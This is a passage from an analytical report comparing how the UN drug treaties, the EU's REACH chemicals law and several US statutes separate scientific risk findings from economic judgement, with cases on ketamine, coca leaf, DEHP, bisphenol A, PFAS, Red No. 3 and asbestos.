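The lawyers stressed that other views were possible and that the Commission could vote on its own competence. They had found two earlier cases that suggested the opposite of their view. In 1991 the WHO recommended removing a substance from the schedules, and the Commission unanimously agreed. Later in the 1990s, Spain proposed listing whole families of chemicals related to controlled drugs. The WHO recommended a much narrower extension, which the Commission adopted, and there is no record of any action on the rest of the proposal.

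Martin Jelsma, a researcher at the Transnational Institute (TNI) in Amsterdam, replied in *The ketamine controversy, continued* (2015), which the Global Drug Policy Observatory at Swansea University republished. He accepted that the Commission may reject a WHO recommendation to list a drug, or choose a different schedule, but argued that it has this discretion only after the WHO has found that the drug meets the treaty's minimum conditions. He therefore considered the cases in which the Commission declined to list a drug irrelevant, and said that nobody had found a case in which it listed one against the WHO's advice. He warned that if the other factors were enough by themselves, two thirds of the Commission could list any substance, however harmless. He expected the painkiller tramadol and the stimulant plant khat to be next.

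The writer for the O'Neill Institute agreed with the UN lawyers that the WHO has no veto. The writer reasoned that medicine and science are only two of the six kinds of factor the treaty names, and that it would be odd if an international organisation's advice could override governments' votes. But the writer opposed listing ketamine, because the economic and social factors also counted against listing.

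Jelsma has the stronger argument about past practice. The order of the paragraphs in Article 2 also supports him, since the Commission's power comes immediately after a paragraph on the assessment that the WHO sends when its findings are positive. The UN lawyers quoted the Commentary's point about the purpose of the treaty but did not answer it, and dealt only with the word "determinative".

The Commentary applies less well to ketamine than those who relied on it suggested. The passage they cited concerns a substance without the dangerous properties, but ketamine can cause hallucinations. It is more doubtful whether ketamine abuse creates a problem serious enough to warrant international control (step 3). That is partly a social judgement, so the WHO has a weaker claim to the last word on it.

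The Commission never resolved the question. In March 2015 it postponed its decision on ketamine and asked for more information. The WHO's committee reviewed the drug again that November and gave the same advice, and the Commission did not list it in 2016. Kenya's delegate raised ketamine again in March 2026, saying that misuse was increasing. In August 2026 the FDA invited comments in a further notice on eight substances, including another anaesthetic, etomidate, and on how scheduling changes would affect supply.

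### The cannabis vote

Governments can also split almost evenly over a change the WHO recommends. Cannabis used to be in both Schedule I and Schedule IV of the 1961 Convention. The WHO recommended removing it from Schedule IV, the list for especially dangerous drugs without offsetting medical advantages, and keeping it in Schedule I. On 2 December 2020 the Commission agreed by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention.

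Abstentions do not count under the 1961 voting rule, so the recommendation needed at least 27 of the 52 votes, which is exactly what it received. It could have failed without any change in the WHO's judgement about the medical value of cannabis. If one government had switched sides, the vote would have tied and cannabis would have stayed where it was. Under the two-thirds rule of the 1971 Convention, the recommendation would have fallen nine votes short.

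### The coca leaf review

People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves and drunk coca tea for thousands of years. The leaves of cultivated varieties contain 0.11 to 1.02 percent cocaine by dry weight. WHO committees concluded in the 1950s that chewing coca was a form of addiction, and the leaf went into Schedule I of the 1961 Convention, which limits use to medicine and science. Bolivia, with support from Colombia, asked for a new review in 2023. A recommendation to remove the leaf from the schedules would have gone to the Commission for a vote.

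Four teams of academics examined the research for the WHO and, according to Jelsma and Walsh in *Coca Chronicles*, found no evidence of "clinically meaningful public health harms" and no significant potential for dependence or abuse. The expert committee, which met in October 2025, was a little more cautious. Its findings, reprinted in the FDA notice, include a study of more than 1,300 people who chewed coca, in which 2.3 percent of those who had ever chewed it met the criterion for dependence. The committee knew of no fatal overdose after traditional use, but noted that chewing or swallowing the leaf can produce blood cocaine levels that overlap with those of people who inhale or inject the drug. It concluded that traditional use "does not appear to pose a particularly serious public health risk", but that long-term safety was not well documented.

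The committee nevertheless recommended keeping coca leaf in Schedule I, for two main reasons:

- The leaf is convertible into cocaine. The WHO's guidance defines a substance as convertible if the ease and yield of the process make it "practicable and profitable" for an illegal manufacturer to turn it into a controlled drug. Making cocaine from coca takes no special expertise or equipment. On the committee's figures, a hectare of coca bushes yields 4.2 tonnes of fresh leaves a year, enough for about 5 kilograms of cocaine hydrochloride, the usual powder form.
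- Cocaine production was growing, by 34 percent in 2023 alone. In those circumstances, the committee thought that reducing or removing controls on the leaf could pose "an especially serious risk to public health".

It also recognised the leaf's cultural and therapeutic importance to Indigenous peoples, and observed that some national laws make exemptions for traditional use.

The WHO's definition of convertibility includes profit, so the expert finding depends directly on an economic fact. Profit counts as a cause of harm, because criminals are more likely to make cocaine where it is profitable. The definition does not include the value of coca tea to the people who grow the coca and drink the tea.

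The Commission did not vote on coca in March 2026. WHO (2026) explains that no vote was necessary because the recommendation involved no change. The chair announced only that no scheduling action was foreseen, so the WHO's claim in the same statement that the Commission "confirmed" its conclusion is too strong.

Under the 1961 Convention, the Commission can change the schedules only in accordance with a WHO recommendation, so it cannot make a change that the WHO advises against. Supporters of reform had argued that legal exports of coca products would give farmers an alternative to supplying the cocaine trade, but governments never had to weigh that argument in a vote.

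### Whether policy entered the scientific stage

Jelsma and John Walsh argue that the committee looked for a way to avoid a political fight. A recommendation to remove coca from the schedules altogether would have been the first of its kind since the treaty took effect. The United States had said that removal would "only reward the narcoterrorists". France had predicted that it would put more cocaine on the market, and Peru had predicted that it would give organised crime an incentive. Steve Rolles of the Transform Drug Policy Foundation, a British campaign group, made a similar complaint in Filter's *"Moral Bankruptcy" as WHO Opts to Maintain Global Coca Prohibition*. He said he might have expected such a decision from a political body but had hoped for better from the scientific side of the UN.

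Part of the dispute is about the word "convertible". TNI's *Coca review denouement* (2026), a critical statement to the Commission, argues that the word covers only precursors, which are chemicals whose molecules are changed into those of a drug. Cocaine is already in the leaf, and a solvent only separates it out. The statement adds that the committee has never used convertibility to recommend listing any other plant, although it has reviewed cannabis, khat, kratom and poppy straw. WHO officials answered that, in the spirit of the treaty, the manufacturing process does not matter if it is easy to make something dangerous from the substance.

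The critics have a reasonable case on the wording, but it does not show that the committee invented the argument for political purposes in 2025. An earlier committee had already said in 1992 that coca leaf was appropriately scheduled because cocaine was "readily extractable" from it. Jelsma and Walsh mention this and regard it as a mistake, made without a proper study.

Their objection to the second reason is stronger. The committee predicted that weaker controls would increase the danger to health, but did not explain which controls would disappear. The critics point out that the 1961 treaty has separate articles on growing coca, which would still apply if the leaf were removed from the schedules. Smugglers would also be unlikely to extract cocaine from exported tea. Jelsma and Walsh estimate that a kilogram would take about 700,000 tea bags, costing almost $90,000 in Colombian shops, while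 cocaine sells wholesale in Europe for about $20,000 a kilogram.

The critics go too far, however, in claiming that every control on international trade would stay the same. Article 2 of the treaty applies Article 31's system of import certificates and export authorisations to scheduled drugs. Coca leaf would no longer be one, and the critics do not list Article 31 among the provisions that would still protect against diversion. The tea-bag calculation is also of little use for assessing bulk shipments of leaves, which would be much cheaper. The committee could have started with these points to justify its prediction.

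A forecast of what would happen if governments relaxed the controls is different from a finding about how coca leaf affects people who chew it. The forecast compares policy options, so it belongs to risk management as the American report of 1983 defines it. The drug treaties make such judgements hard to avoid because the WHO has to recommend controls as well as describe dangers. The committee could therefore have ended up discussing the cocaine market without any pressure from governments.

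The critics also distrust the selection of people and evidence. According to Jelsma and Walsh, the WHO secretariat chose 14 experts and deliberately left out anyone from the Andean region or with previous expertise on coca, in case they had preconceived opinions. Observers from the UN's drug control agencies attended, and they and a WHO lawyer gave legal advice on the treaty. The secretariat refused to invite an observer from the UN human rights office or anyone with Indigenous expertise. Long passages on social and human rights questions appeared only in an annex shown to the committee but not to the public.

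None of this proves that the observers or the governments' speeches changed the result. The critics do not support strict separation either, since they wanted the committee to consider Indigenous rights. Their complaint of unequal treatment is stronger, because the WHO held that Indigenous rights were outside the committee's mandate, yet the committee considered how a change in the law might affect the cocaine trade. The committee then treated national exemptions as answering the social question, although these do not protect Andean migrants in Europe, who can face prosecution for bringing coca products home.

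TNI wants an independent panel to clarify how the criteria apply to plants, extracts and precursors. In 2025 the Commission set up a panel of 19 experts to recommend improvements to the drug control system, before a review in 2029. The International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC), a network of campaign groups, reported on the March session in *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026). It considers the panel's membership well balanced but notes that governments already doubt whether the experts can act independently.

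## Two expert committees under the EU chemicals law REACH

The drug treaties leave most economic and social factors to governments and appoint no expert body to study them. The European Union's main chemicals law, the 2006 regulation REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), assigns that work to an expert committee. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) studies the danger, and the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) studies the costs, benefits and alternatives. Both belong to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki and advise the European Commission, the EU's executive.

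REACH is an EU law, but like the treaties it works through lists in annexes, and national governments vote on changes to them. Governments nominate the members of both committees and ECHA's management board appoints them, but governments are not allowed to instruct them. RAC also gives opinions on how to classify the hazards of chemicals, including glyphosate.

### Three routes to control

| Route | What has to be shown | Where economics enters |
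|---|---|---|
| Identification as a substance of very high concern | The substance has certain dangerous properties | Nowhere |
| Authorisation of a use | The risk is adequately controlled, or the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists | In SEAC's opinion and the Commission's decision |
| Restriction | The risk is unacceptable and needs action across the EU | In SEAC's opinion, the Commission's draft and the member states' vote |

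Identification depends on a substance's intrinsic properties. A substance qualifies if it causes cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, or if it is persistent, builds up in living things and is toxic. Extreme persistence and build-up are enough without toxicity. Other substances, such as some hormone disruptors, qualify if there is evidence of probable serious effects of equivalent concern. Neither RAC nor SEAC takes part. A separate committee of member state representatives has to agree unanimously, and if it cannot, the Commission decides. The immediate duties are light, mainly to tell customers that a product contains the substance, so leaving economics out at this stage does little harm.

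The Commission may later move the substance to the authorisation list, Annex XIV. Priority normally goes to substances used in large volumes or in ways that spread them widely, so exposure matters here too. After a cut-off date, nobody may use a listed substance without an authorisation unless the law exempts the use.

A company can get an authorisation on either of two grounds. The Commission must grant it if the risk is adequately controlled, which in practice means that exposure stays below a level considered safe. This ground is not available for persistent substances of very high concern or for those without a known safe level. The Commission may grant an authorisation for these substances only if the socioeconomic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

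RAC and SEAC give opinions on every application, normally within ten months. RAC's finding affects which questions SEAC has to answer. If RAC confirms adequate control, SEAC concentrates on whether suitable alternatives are available, and if RAC does not, SEAC also considers whether the benefits outweigh the risk (ECHA, 2016).

Tervane, the imaginary solvent, has no safe level, so the owners of the sealed degreasing machines would have to argue that the benefits of using it outweigh the risks, even though their machines cause almost no cancers. They would win that argument easily, but a substitute exists, so their application could still fail unless they showed that the substitute was too expensive to be suitable.

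Restriction instead puts the burden of proof on the authority that proposes it. Companies may keep using a substance until the EU restricts it.

### How a restriction passes

ECHA's *Handling restriction proposals under REACH* (2023) sets out most of the procedure and its deadlines:

1. A member state announces that it will propose a restriction, or ECHA does so, usually at the Commission's request. It then has 12 months to submit a report.
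2. RAC and SEAC check that the report meets the legal requirements, and ECHA opens a six-month public consultation.
3. RAC adopts its opinion within nine months of the start of the consultation. It evaluates the risk, whether existing measures are sufficient, and how effective and practical the restriction would be. Where relevant, it also assesses the risks of the alternatives.
4. SEAC evaluates the costs, the benefits and the feasibility of alternatives. ECHA publishes its draft opinion for a further 60 days of comments.
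5. SEAC adopts its final opinion within 12 months of the report's publication. ECHA can allow three more months if RAC's opinion differs significantly from the proposal.
6. The Commission drafts an amendment to Annex XVII, the list of restrictions, within three months of receiving the opinions. It must explain in detail any departure from the proposal or failure to take the opinions into account.
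7. Officials from the member states vote on the draft. Approval takes at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then normally have three months in which either can block it on limited legal grounds.

The two committees work side by side for most of this time, but RAC finishes its opinion before SEAC does, so in that sense the procedure still has two stages. When they study alternatives, RAC assesses how dangerous a substitute is, and SEAC assesses whether users could afford it and make it work.

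Neither opinion binds the Commission. A negative opinion from RAC does not end the proposal, and SEAC gives its opinion whatever RAC concludes. Under the Stockholm Convention, a negative finding by the treaty's committee normally ends the proposal.

A shorter procedure applies to substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm and that consumers might use. The Commission can propose restricting these without consulting either committee, so no expert body has to assess the economic effects before the member states vote.

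### DEHP and the word "proportional"

DEHP is a plasticiser, a chemical that makes PVC plastic soft, and the EU classifies it as toxic to reproduction. Companies that recycle old PVC applied for an authorisation because the waste they process contains DEHP. RAC and SEAC completed their opinion in autumn 2014.

The applicants' assessment of workers' exposure did not cover the wide range of workplaces in the application, and RAC could not suggest conditions specific enough to make up for that. It recommended a short review period. SEAC had an estimate of what society would lose if recycling stopped, but nobody could quantify the harm to health, so SEAC assessed it qualitatively. It concluded that authorising the use "would be proportional". Its arguments included a "political and societal incentive to promote recycling".

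The European Parliament objected in a resolution of 25 November 2015, concerned that the committees had strayed into policy and done analysis that the applicants should have done.

ECHA replied that neither committee is designed to make policy judgements and that both do their own calculations only to check an applicant's work. It conceded, however, that the remark about recycling, though not decisive, could seem inconsistent with a scientific role. It also conceded that the word "proportional" was a mistake, because SEAC does not have to judge proportionality when a company seeks an authorisation. The standard wording is that SEAC has no reservations that would change the applicant's conclusion that the benefits outweigh the risk.

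This correction changes less than it appears to, because a committee that has no reservations about that conclusion has still accepted a comparison of benefits and risks. In the DEHP case, the comparison was between a sum of money and a verbal description of possible reproductive harm. No economic method can determine which is larger without a judgement about how much of that harm is acceptable for the sake of recycling. Parliament was right to see that as a policy judgement, and it would have been one even if SEAC had used the standard wording.

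SEAC can still justifiably comment on the balance, because without its view the Commission would have to compare the same incomplete evidence with less help. ECHA's position on restrictions is easier to defend. SEAC gives a view on the proportionality of a restriction, but "proportionality" here refers only to costs and benefits, and the Commission and member states can bring in other considerations.

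Secrecy made the dispute worse. The confidential version of the applicants' socioeconomic analysis had 82 pages and the public version had five, so members of Parliament could not check most of the cost evidence. By 2016 ECHA had changed the format of new applications so that all essential information would be public. The Commission granted the authorisation in June 2016 despite the non-binding resolution.

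### Bisphenol A in till receipts

Bisphenol A helps produce the print on thermal paper, which shops use for receipts, and some of it passes through the skin of people who handle the receipts. France proposed a restriction in 2014. RAC concluded in June 2015 that the chemical posed a risk to the unborn children of pregnant cashiers but that the risk to consumers was adequately controlled.

In December 2015 SEAC compared the restriction's benefits with its costs and found that it was "unlikely to be proportionate". SEAC added that there might be "favourable distributional and affordability considerations". ECHA later cited this opinion as an example of how SEAC leaves room for reasons beyond costs and benefits.

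As an invented example of such reasons, suppose safer receipts cost $100 million a year and prevent harm worth $20 million. The restriction fails a cost-benefit test by five to one. But if 400 million shoppers share the cost, each pays 25 cents a year, while the harm falls on the children of a small number of low-paid workers who have little say over which paper the till uses. A government could reasonably decide that shoppers should pay, without changing the estimate of either the costs or the harm.

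The Commission restricted bisphenol A in December 2016. Since January 2020, the restriction has banned EU sales of thermal paper containing 0.02 percent or more of the chemical by weight.

Because the opinions were separate, SEAC could report an unwelcome result without casting doubt on RAC's finding about cashiers, and supporters of the restriction did not have to exaggerate the danger to overcome the economic objection. Anyone who disagreed with the Commission could also see that it was giving the distribution of harm more weight than the total cost.

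Some paper makers replaced bisphenol A with bisphenol S, a close chemical relative. The EU has since classified bisphenol S as also toxic to reproduction, and in January 2023 ECHA added it to the list of substances of very high concern.

### The PFAS proposal

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that break down extremely slowly because their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong. They repel water and grease and withstand heat, and manufacturers use them in products from rain jackets to semiconductors. *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, by the law firm CMS, puts the number of PFAS covered by the proposed restriction at around 14,000. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) puts the number that exist at about 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400.

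The Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway submitted the proposal in January 2023. It covered the manufacture, sale and use of the whole class, and compared a complete ban after 18 months with a ban that gave particular uses a further 5 or 12 years. The consultation that year drew more than 5,600 comments, according to *ECHAs update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*, a presentation by an agency official (de la Flor Tejero, 2026). Many concerned uses that the five countries had not examined in detail. Their revised report of June 2025 assessed eight more sectors.

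RAC adopted its opinion on 2 March 2026. It confirmed the hazards and risks of PFAS, found existing measures insufficient and concluded that the EU needed a further restriction. CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026) explains that RAC considers any release potentially harmful because it treats PFAS as having no safe threshold. RAC also wanted strict conditions on any exemption. Suppliers would have to label products and give instructions for safe use and disposal, factories would need site plans for managing PFAS, and companies would have to report to the authorities.

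SEAC agreed its draft opinion on 10 March. It considered a ban with exemptions for specific uses the most appropriate measure. According to SpecialChem's *ECHA supports EU-wide restriction on PFAS* (2026), the exemptions are needed because banning some uses immediately would do more harm than good overall.

SEAC supported RAC's conditions for exempted uses in principle but said it "cannot conclude whether these specific measures are proportionate", as quoted in the European Rubber Journal's *PFAS committees back EU-wide restrictions, with derogations*. It also had some concerns about whether authorities could enforce the conditions.

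The other gap was the eight late sectors, which neither committee evaluated in detail: printing, seals, machinery, further medical uses, military equipment, explosives, technical textiles and a group of broader industrial uses. SEAC recommended evaluating them as soon as possible and granting every use in them a time-limited exemption in the meantime.

Missing information therefore has opposite effects in the two committees. RAC treats the lack of a known safe level as a reason to control every release, while SEAC treats the lack of an evaluation as a reason to let a use continue for now. Both positions are defensible. SEAC's reduces the risk of banning a product that a hospital turns out to need, but it also gives companies less reason to provide evidence quickly, particularly if the Commission were to extend the temporary exemptions.

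The consultation on the draft closed on 25 May with 3,511 comments from more than 3,200 organisations and about 250 individuals in 44 countries. SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) reported that SEAC again backed a ban with specific exceptions. The new legislation was expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026), but the member states must still vote after the Commission presents its draft.

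### Costs with a price and harms without one

Makers of fluoropolymers, the PFAS plastics in non-stick pans, cables and industrial valves, have long argued that a ban on all PFAS is disproportionate. They say fluoropolymer molecules are too large to enter living cells, and that the evidence of harm comes from other PFAS. Users in electronics, energy and medicine add that they have no substitute that performs as well. Supporters of a ban on all PFAS reply that factories release smaller PFAS when making fluoropolymers, and that waste treatment can release more. They also fear that if chemicals were banned one at a time, companies would replace each with a similar one, as happened with bisphenol A.

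The industry's objection is partly about science, and RAC has rejected that part. It found that PFAS warranted restriction as a group from a risk assessment point of view, according to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*. The question of substitutes properly belongs to SEAC, and the answer differs from use to use. Few people would accept the same economic argument for ski wax and semiconductors, which are both among the 14 sectors that the committees examined closely.

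Environmental groups have the opposite complaint, that SEAC's method favours whatever can be given a price. A manufacturer can report the cost of new equipment or lost sales to the nearest thousand euros, but nobody can price a contaminated river or a slightly weaker immune system that precisely. The EEB, a network of environmental groups, nevertheless welcomed both opinions in *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026). It wants exemptions to be few and strictly limited in time.

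A cost per cancer avoided, like the one for tervane, cannot be calculated for most PFAS because the relation between dose and harm is unknown. Analysts of very persistent chemicals therefore tend to use emissions as a stand-in for harm and calculate the cost of each kilogram kept out of the environment.

Suppose that banning PFAS in one product costs €10 million and prevents 10 tonnes of emissions, while banning them in another costs €50 million and prevents 100 kilograms. The first ban costs €1,000 per kilogram of emissions prevented and the second €500,000. If a kilogram does similar harm in both cases, this comparison shows which ban to adopt first, but not whether either is worth the money, because no one has put a value on preventing a kilogram of emissions.

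Huppe (2026), in *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’*, reports that health care associated with PFAS exposure in Europe costs an estimated €52 billion to €84 billion a year. SEAC could not simply use that figure as the benefit of a ban, because part of the exposure comes from PFAS already in soil and water, which a ban on new uses would not remove. A yearly figure also misses some of the benefit of stopping now, since PFAS released this year will still be in the environment in several decades.

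SEAC's record partly supports the environmental groups. In the DEHP case, SEAC had a monetary estimate for the cost of ending recycling but none for the health effects, and its opinion favoured the recyclers. But it backed a broad ban on PFAS even though much of the benefit had no monetary estimate, and for bisphenol A it pointed out considerations that its own comparison had left out. SEAC does take account of effects it cannot quantify, but it has no agreed method for weighting them.

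The supply of evidence is a more practical problem. Organisations submitted more than nine in ten of the comments on the PFAS draft, and many of them were probably companies or trade associations, since these have the figures on costs and uses. SEAC can check what they send, but it has few other sources. The EU's proposed concept of essential use, which comes from the ozone treaty, would partly avoid this problem because the test is whether society needs a use at all.

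### What the second committee costs in time

ECHA's committees missed their deadlines for PFAS by years. If the periods run from the start of the consultation on 22 March 2023, the dates compare as follows:

| Step | Legal deadline | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAC's opinion | December 2023 | 2 March 2026 | 26 months |
| SEAC's final opinion | March 2024 | 19 November 2026 | Almost 32 months |

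SEAC finished about eight and a half months after RAC, where the law allows three. By this measure, the second committee accounts for less than six months of the delay, and most of the delay had built up before RAC finished. The second committee's true share could be larger, because the committees went through the sectors in parallel and slow work on costs and alternatives may have held up RAC as well. The size of the proposal mattered more than either effect, because the procedure was designed for a single chemical or a small group, and this proposal covered thousands of chemicals in almost every industry.

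The bisphenol A restriction is more typical. SEAC gave its economic opinion six months after RAC gave its own, and the Commission and member states then took a year to adopt the restriction.

Delay causes harm, and with persistent chemicals the harm grows because emissions accumulate from year to year. The European Court of Auditors described the EU's progress on PFAS as slow in a "race against time" and found its legal framework poorly suited to them. Dropping SEAC would not fix every problem the auditors identified. For example, a third of member states carry out no checks to enforce existing PFAS restrictions under chemicals law.

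The procedure takes time, but it gives the Commission an economic opinion that it can publish, question and overrule without changing the findings on risk. The long consultations also reveal uses before the decision. The eight additional PFAS sectors were identified while the proposal was still under evaluation, whereas the aerospace industry's need for UV-328 emerged only after the Stockholm listing. The committees did not evaluate the eight sectors in detail, but the Commission at least knows which exemptions lack that evaluation.

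## United States laws that bar cost from the first decision

The EU assigns economic questions to a second committee, whereas several American laws leave one agency in charge throughout but forbid it to consider cost in its first decision. The National Academies committee recommended a similar approach in 1983, with a clear distinction between two kinds of reasoning but no separate institutions, although most of these laws are older than its report. Courts enforce the distinction when a company or campaign group sues to overturn a decision that rested on a forbidden reason.

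### Four wordings

| Law | First decision | Test for the first decision | Where cost enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered Species Act | Whether a species is endangered or threatened | "solely" the best scientific and commercial data available | Protection of habitat, and exemptions |
| Clean Air Act | How much of a pollutant the outdoor air may contain | What is "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety" | States' plans for meeting the standard |
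| Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended in 2016 | Whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors" | Choice of restriction, deadlines and exemptions |
| Delaney Clause of the food law | Whether a food or colour additive is safe | Whether it is found to "induce cancer" in people or animals | Nowhere |

The Delaney Clause deals with hazard in the strict sense, since it bars any additive that causes cancer in an animal at any dose. The other three laws deal with risk: the likelihood that a species will go extinct, the harm from the air people breathe, and the harm from a chemical as people make and use it.

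Only the toxics law explicitly excludes cost. Congress added "solely" to the species law in 1982, a year after President Reagan ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. The House committee responsible wrote that economic considerations had "no relevance" to a species' status. The law's phrase "commercial data" refers to trade in the species, such as sales of skins or shells, not to the cost of protecting it. Such trade can drive an animal to extinction, so it counts as a cause of harm, much as the profit from making cocaine does in the WHO's test for coca leaf.

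### Air quality standards and the Supreme Court

The Clean Air Act's section on air quality standards does not mention cost at all. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its standards for ozone and fine particles, and industry groups argued that it should have taken the expense into account. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned as follows:

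1. The Act instructs EPA to study a pollutant's effects on health, identify a safe level and allow a margin of safety. Cost is not part of these instructions.
2. Other sections of the same Act expressly allow EPA to consider cost, so Congress knew how to grant that power and chose not to do so here.
3. Modest words such as "requisite" and "adequate" cannot conceal so large a power, because Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes".
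4. Industry argued that expensive rules make people poorer and therefore less healthy. Scalia found this link to public health too indirect. He added that cost was "so full of potential for canceling the conclusions drawn from direct health effects" that Congress would have mentioned it.
5. States can consider cost later, when they decide how to meet the standard. A state can go easy on small factories, for example, if power stations can cut the same pollution more cheaply.

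Scalia's remark about cancelling is a good argument for separation in general. A national standard can cost billions of dollars a year, and officials who weighed that cost and the health evidence in a single step could overlook the health evidence.

The ruling is harder to apply to a pollutant with no known safe level, such as fine particles. Tervane, the imaginary solvent, has the same problem. If the five million users of the spray took in 0.02 milligrams a day instead of 2, one of them would still develop cancer each year, and only a complete ban would reduce the number to zero. EPA does not set its air standards at zero, so it has to decide, without considering the cost of further reductions, how much remaining harm is acceptable.

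In a separate opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that EPA could not consider cost, but said that protecting public health does not require removing every risk. EPA could disregard risks that were trivial in context, and it need not shut down industry, since people were not very healthy before industry existed. This reading makes the law workable, but it leaves a large policy judgement, which the 1983 committee would have called risk assessment policy, in the stage that is meant to be about health.

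### Red No. 3 and the Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed for food additives in 1958 and extended to colour additives in 1960, does not make Breyer's allowance for trivial risks. The government lists the colour additives that companies may use, so a dye that fails the clause's test is taken off the list.

In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines, after campaign groups petitioned it to apply the clause. Two studies had found cancer in male rats fed large amounts of the dye. The agency said that the dye causes these tumours through a hormonal process specific to rats, and that the evidence did not support claims that it endangers people at the levels they eat. The clause required the agency to ban the dye anyway. Food makers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using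 it, and drug makers have another year.

The FDA completed only the first of the four steps of risk assessment, hazard identification. Under the clause, the size of the dose, people's exposure and the doubtful relevance of the rat studies were not grounds for allowing the dye. Economic considerations were not grounds either, though there were probably few to weigh in this case because other red colourings exist.

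In the 1980s, the FDA tried to make an exception for very small risks. It approved two cosmetic dyes after estimating the lifetime risk of cancer at 1 in 9 million for one and 1 in 19 billion for the other. A federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) that the clause did not allow such an exception, however trivial the risk.

When the stakes are higher, people who want benefits weighed have to go to Congress. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin after rats developed bladder tumours. It was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and many diabetics and dieters relied on it. Congress blocked the ban within months and required a warning label instead. It dropped the label requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that the rat tumours did not indicate a danger to people. In 1996 Congress also removed pesticide residues from the clause's scope.

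Even the strictest wording did not guarantee a quick ban. The FDA banned Red No. 3 in cosmetics in 1990 because of the rat studies but left it approved in food for another 35 years. An official who thinks a ban is pointless has a reason to delay the finding that would trigger it, and the Delaney Clause provides no later stage for arguing openly against the ban.

### Asbestos before and after 2016

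Asbestos regulation shows what happened when Congress moved cost from the first decision to the second. The original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA restrict a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk", but whether a risk was unreasonable depended partly on the cost of removing it. EPA also had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection.

After ten years of work, EPA issued a rule in 1989 to ban almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 after discounting (giving less weight to benefits that come later), at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the rule. The judges accepted that asbestos causes deadly diseases. Their objections concerned the rest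 of the analysis:

- EPA had compared a ban mainly with doing nothing. It should have started with the least burdensome measure, such as warning labels, and shown why each milder option was inadequate before moving to a stricter one.
- It had not studied the dangers of substitutes well enough. By its own account, making ductile iron pipe might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos-cement pipe.
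- It had discounted costs and benefits inconsistently, and had relied on benefits it could not quantify to justify some of the bans.
- Some of the bans cost too much for the lives they saved. The ban on asbestos pipe would have saved three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. The court remarked that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill more people than several of the banned products.

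The pipe ban resembles the tervane water mains, where each cancer avoided costs $30 million. A court may reasonably consider that too expensive. But under the combined test, the court's objection to the price of one product also overturned the finding that the risk was unreasonable. EPA also had to compare every milder measure, which gave opponents many more points to attack. EPA banned no other existing chemical under this section before Congress rewrote it.

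The 2016 amendment, named after Senator Frank Lautenberg, removed the "least burdensome" requirement and divided the decision in two. EPA first decides whether the risk is unreasonable, without considering cost. If it is, EPA must issue a rule that removes the unreasonable risk. EPA considers costs, benefits and effects on the economy when it chooses the restrictions for that rule. Before deciding on a ban and its deadlines, it also considers whether feasible alternatives will be available. It can grant time-limited exemptions for critical uses that have no feasible safer alternative.

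EPA chose asbestos for one of its first ten evaluations under the new procedure. The most common form of asbestos is chrysotile, which governments have repeatedly failed to list under the Rotterdam Convention. In December 2020 EPA found that chrysotile presented an unreasonable risk in 16 of the 32 uses it examined. In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses it had found to present that risk, including brake linings, gaskets and the filters that some factories use to make chlorine.

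The economic evidence mainly affected the deadlines. In 2022 EPA had proposed giving chlorine makers two years to stop using asbestos. The chlorine makers warned of shortages, as did water companies, which use chlorine to disinfect drinking water. The final rule immediately banned imports of raw asbestos for making chlorine, but it gave factories at least five years to convert, and companies with several plants had up to 12 years to convert the last one. Most asbestos sheet gaskets had to be phased out within two years. EPA did not have to change its view of how dangerous asbestos was to set any of these deadlines.

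The comparison somewhat overstates the new law's advantage, because the second ban had far less to prohibit than the first. By 2024 American industry used only a tiny fraction of the asbestos it had used in the 1970s, and only chlorine makers still imported the raw mineral. Even so, the rule came eight years after the amendment. But because few workers were still exposed, the 2024 ban might well have failed a calculation of dollars per life saved under the old test.

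Chemical companies challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the earlier one. In June 2025, EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule and expected this to take about 30 months, but in July it dropped that plan and said it would defend the rule. The ban stayed in force while the case continued.

### The 2026 House draft on toxic chemicals

The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) has considered amending the toxics law in a discussion draft dated 14 January 2026. In two places, the draft would delete the words that exclude cost.

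The first is section 4(f), which applies when new information suggests that a chemical may pose a significant risk of serious or widespread harm to people. EPA must then either start to act within a set period or publish a finding that the risk is not unreasonable, and it must make that finding without considering cost. If Congress removed the ban on considering cost, EPA could argue that a serious risk was reasonable because controlling it would be expensive, and take no action.

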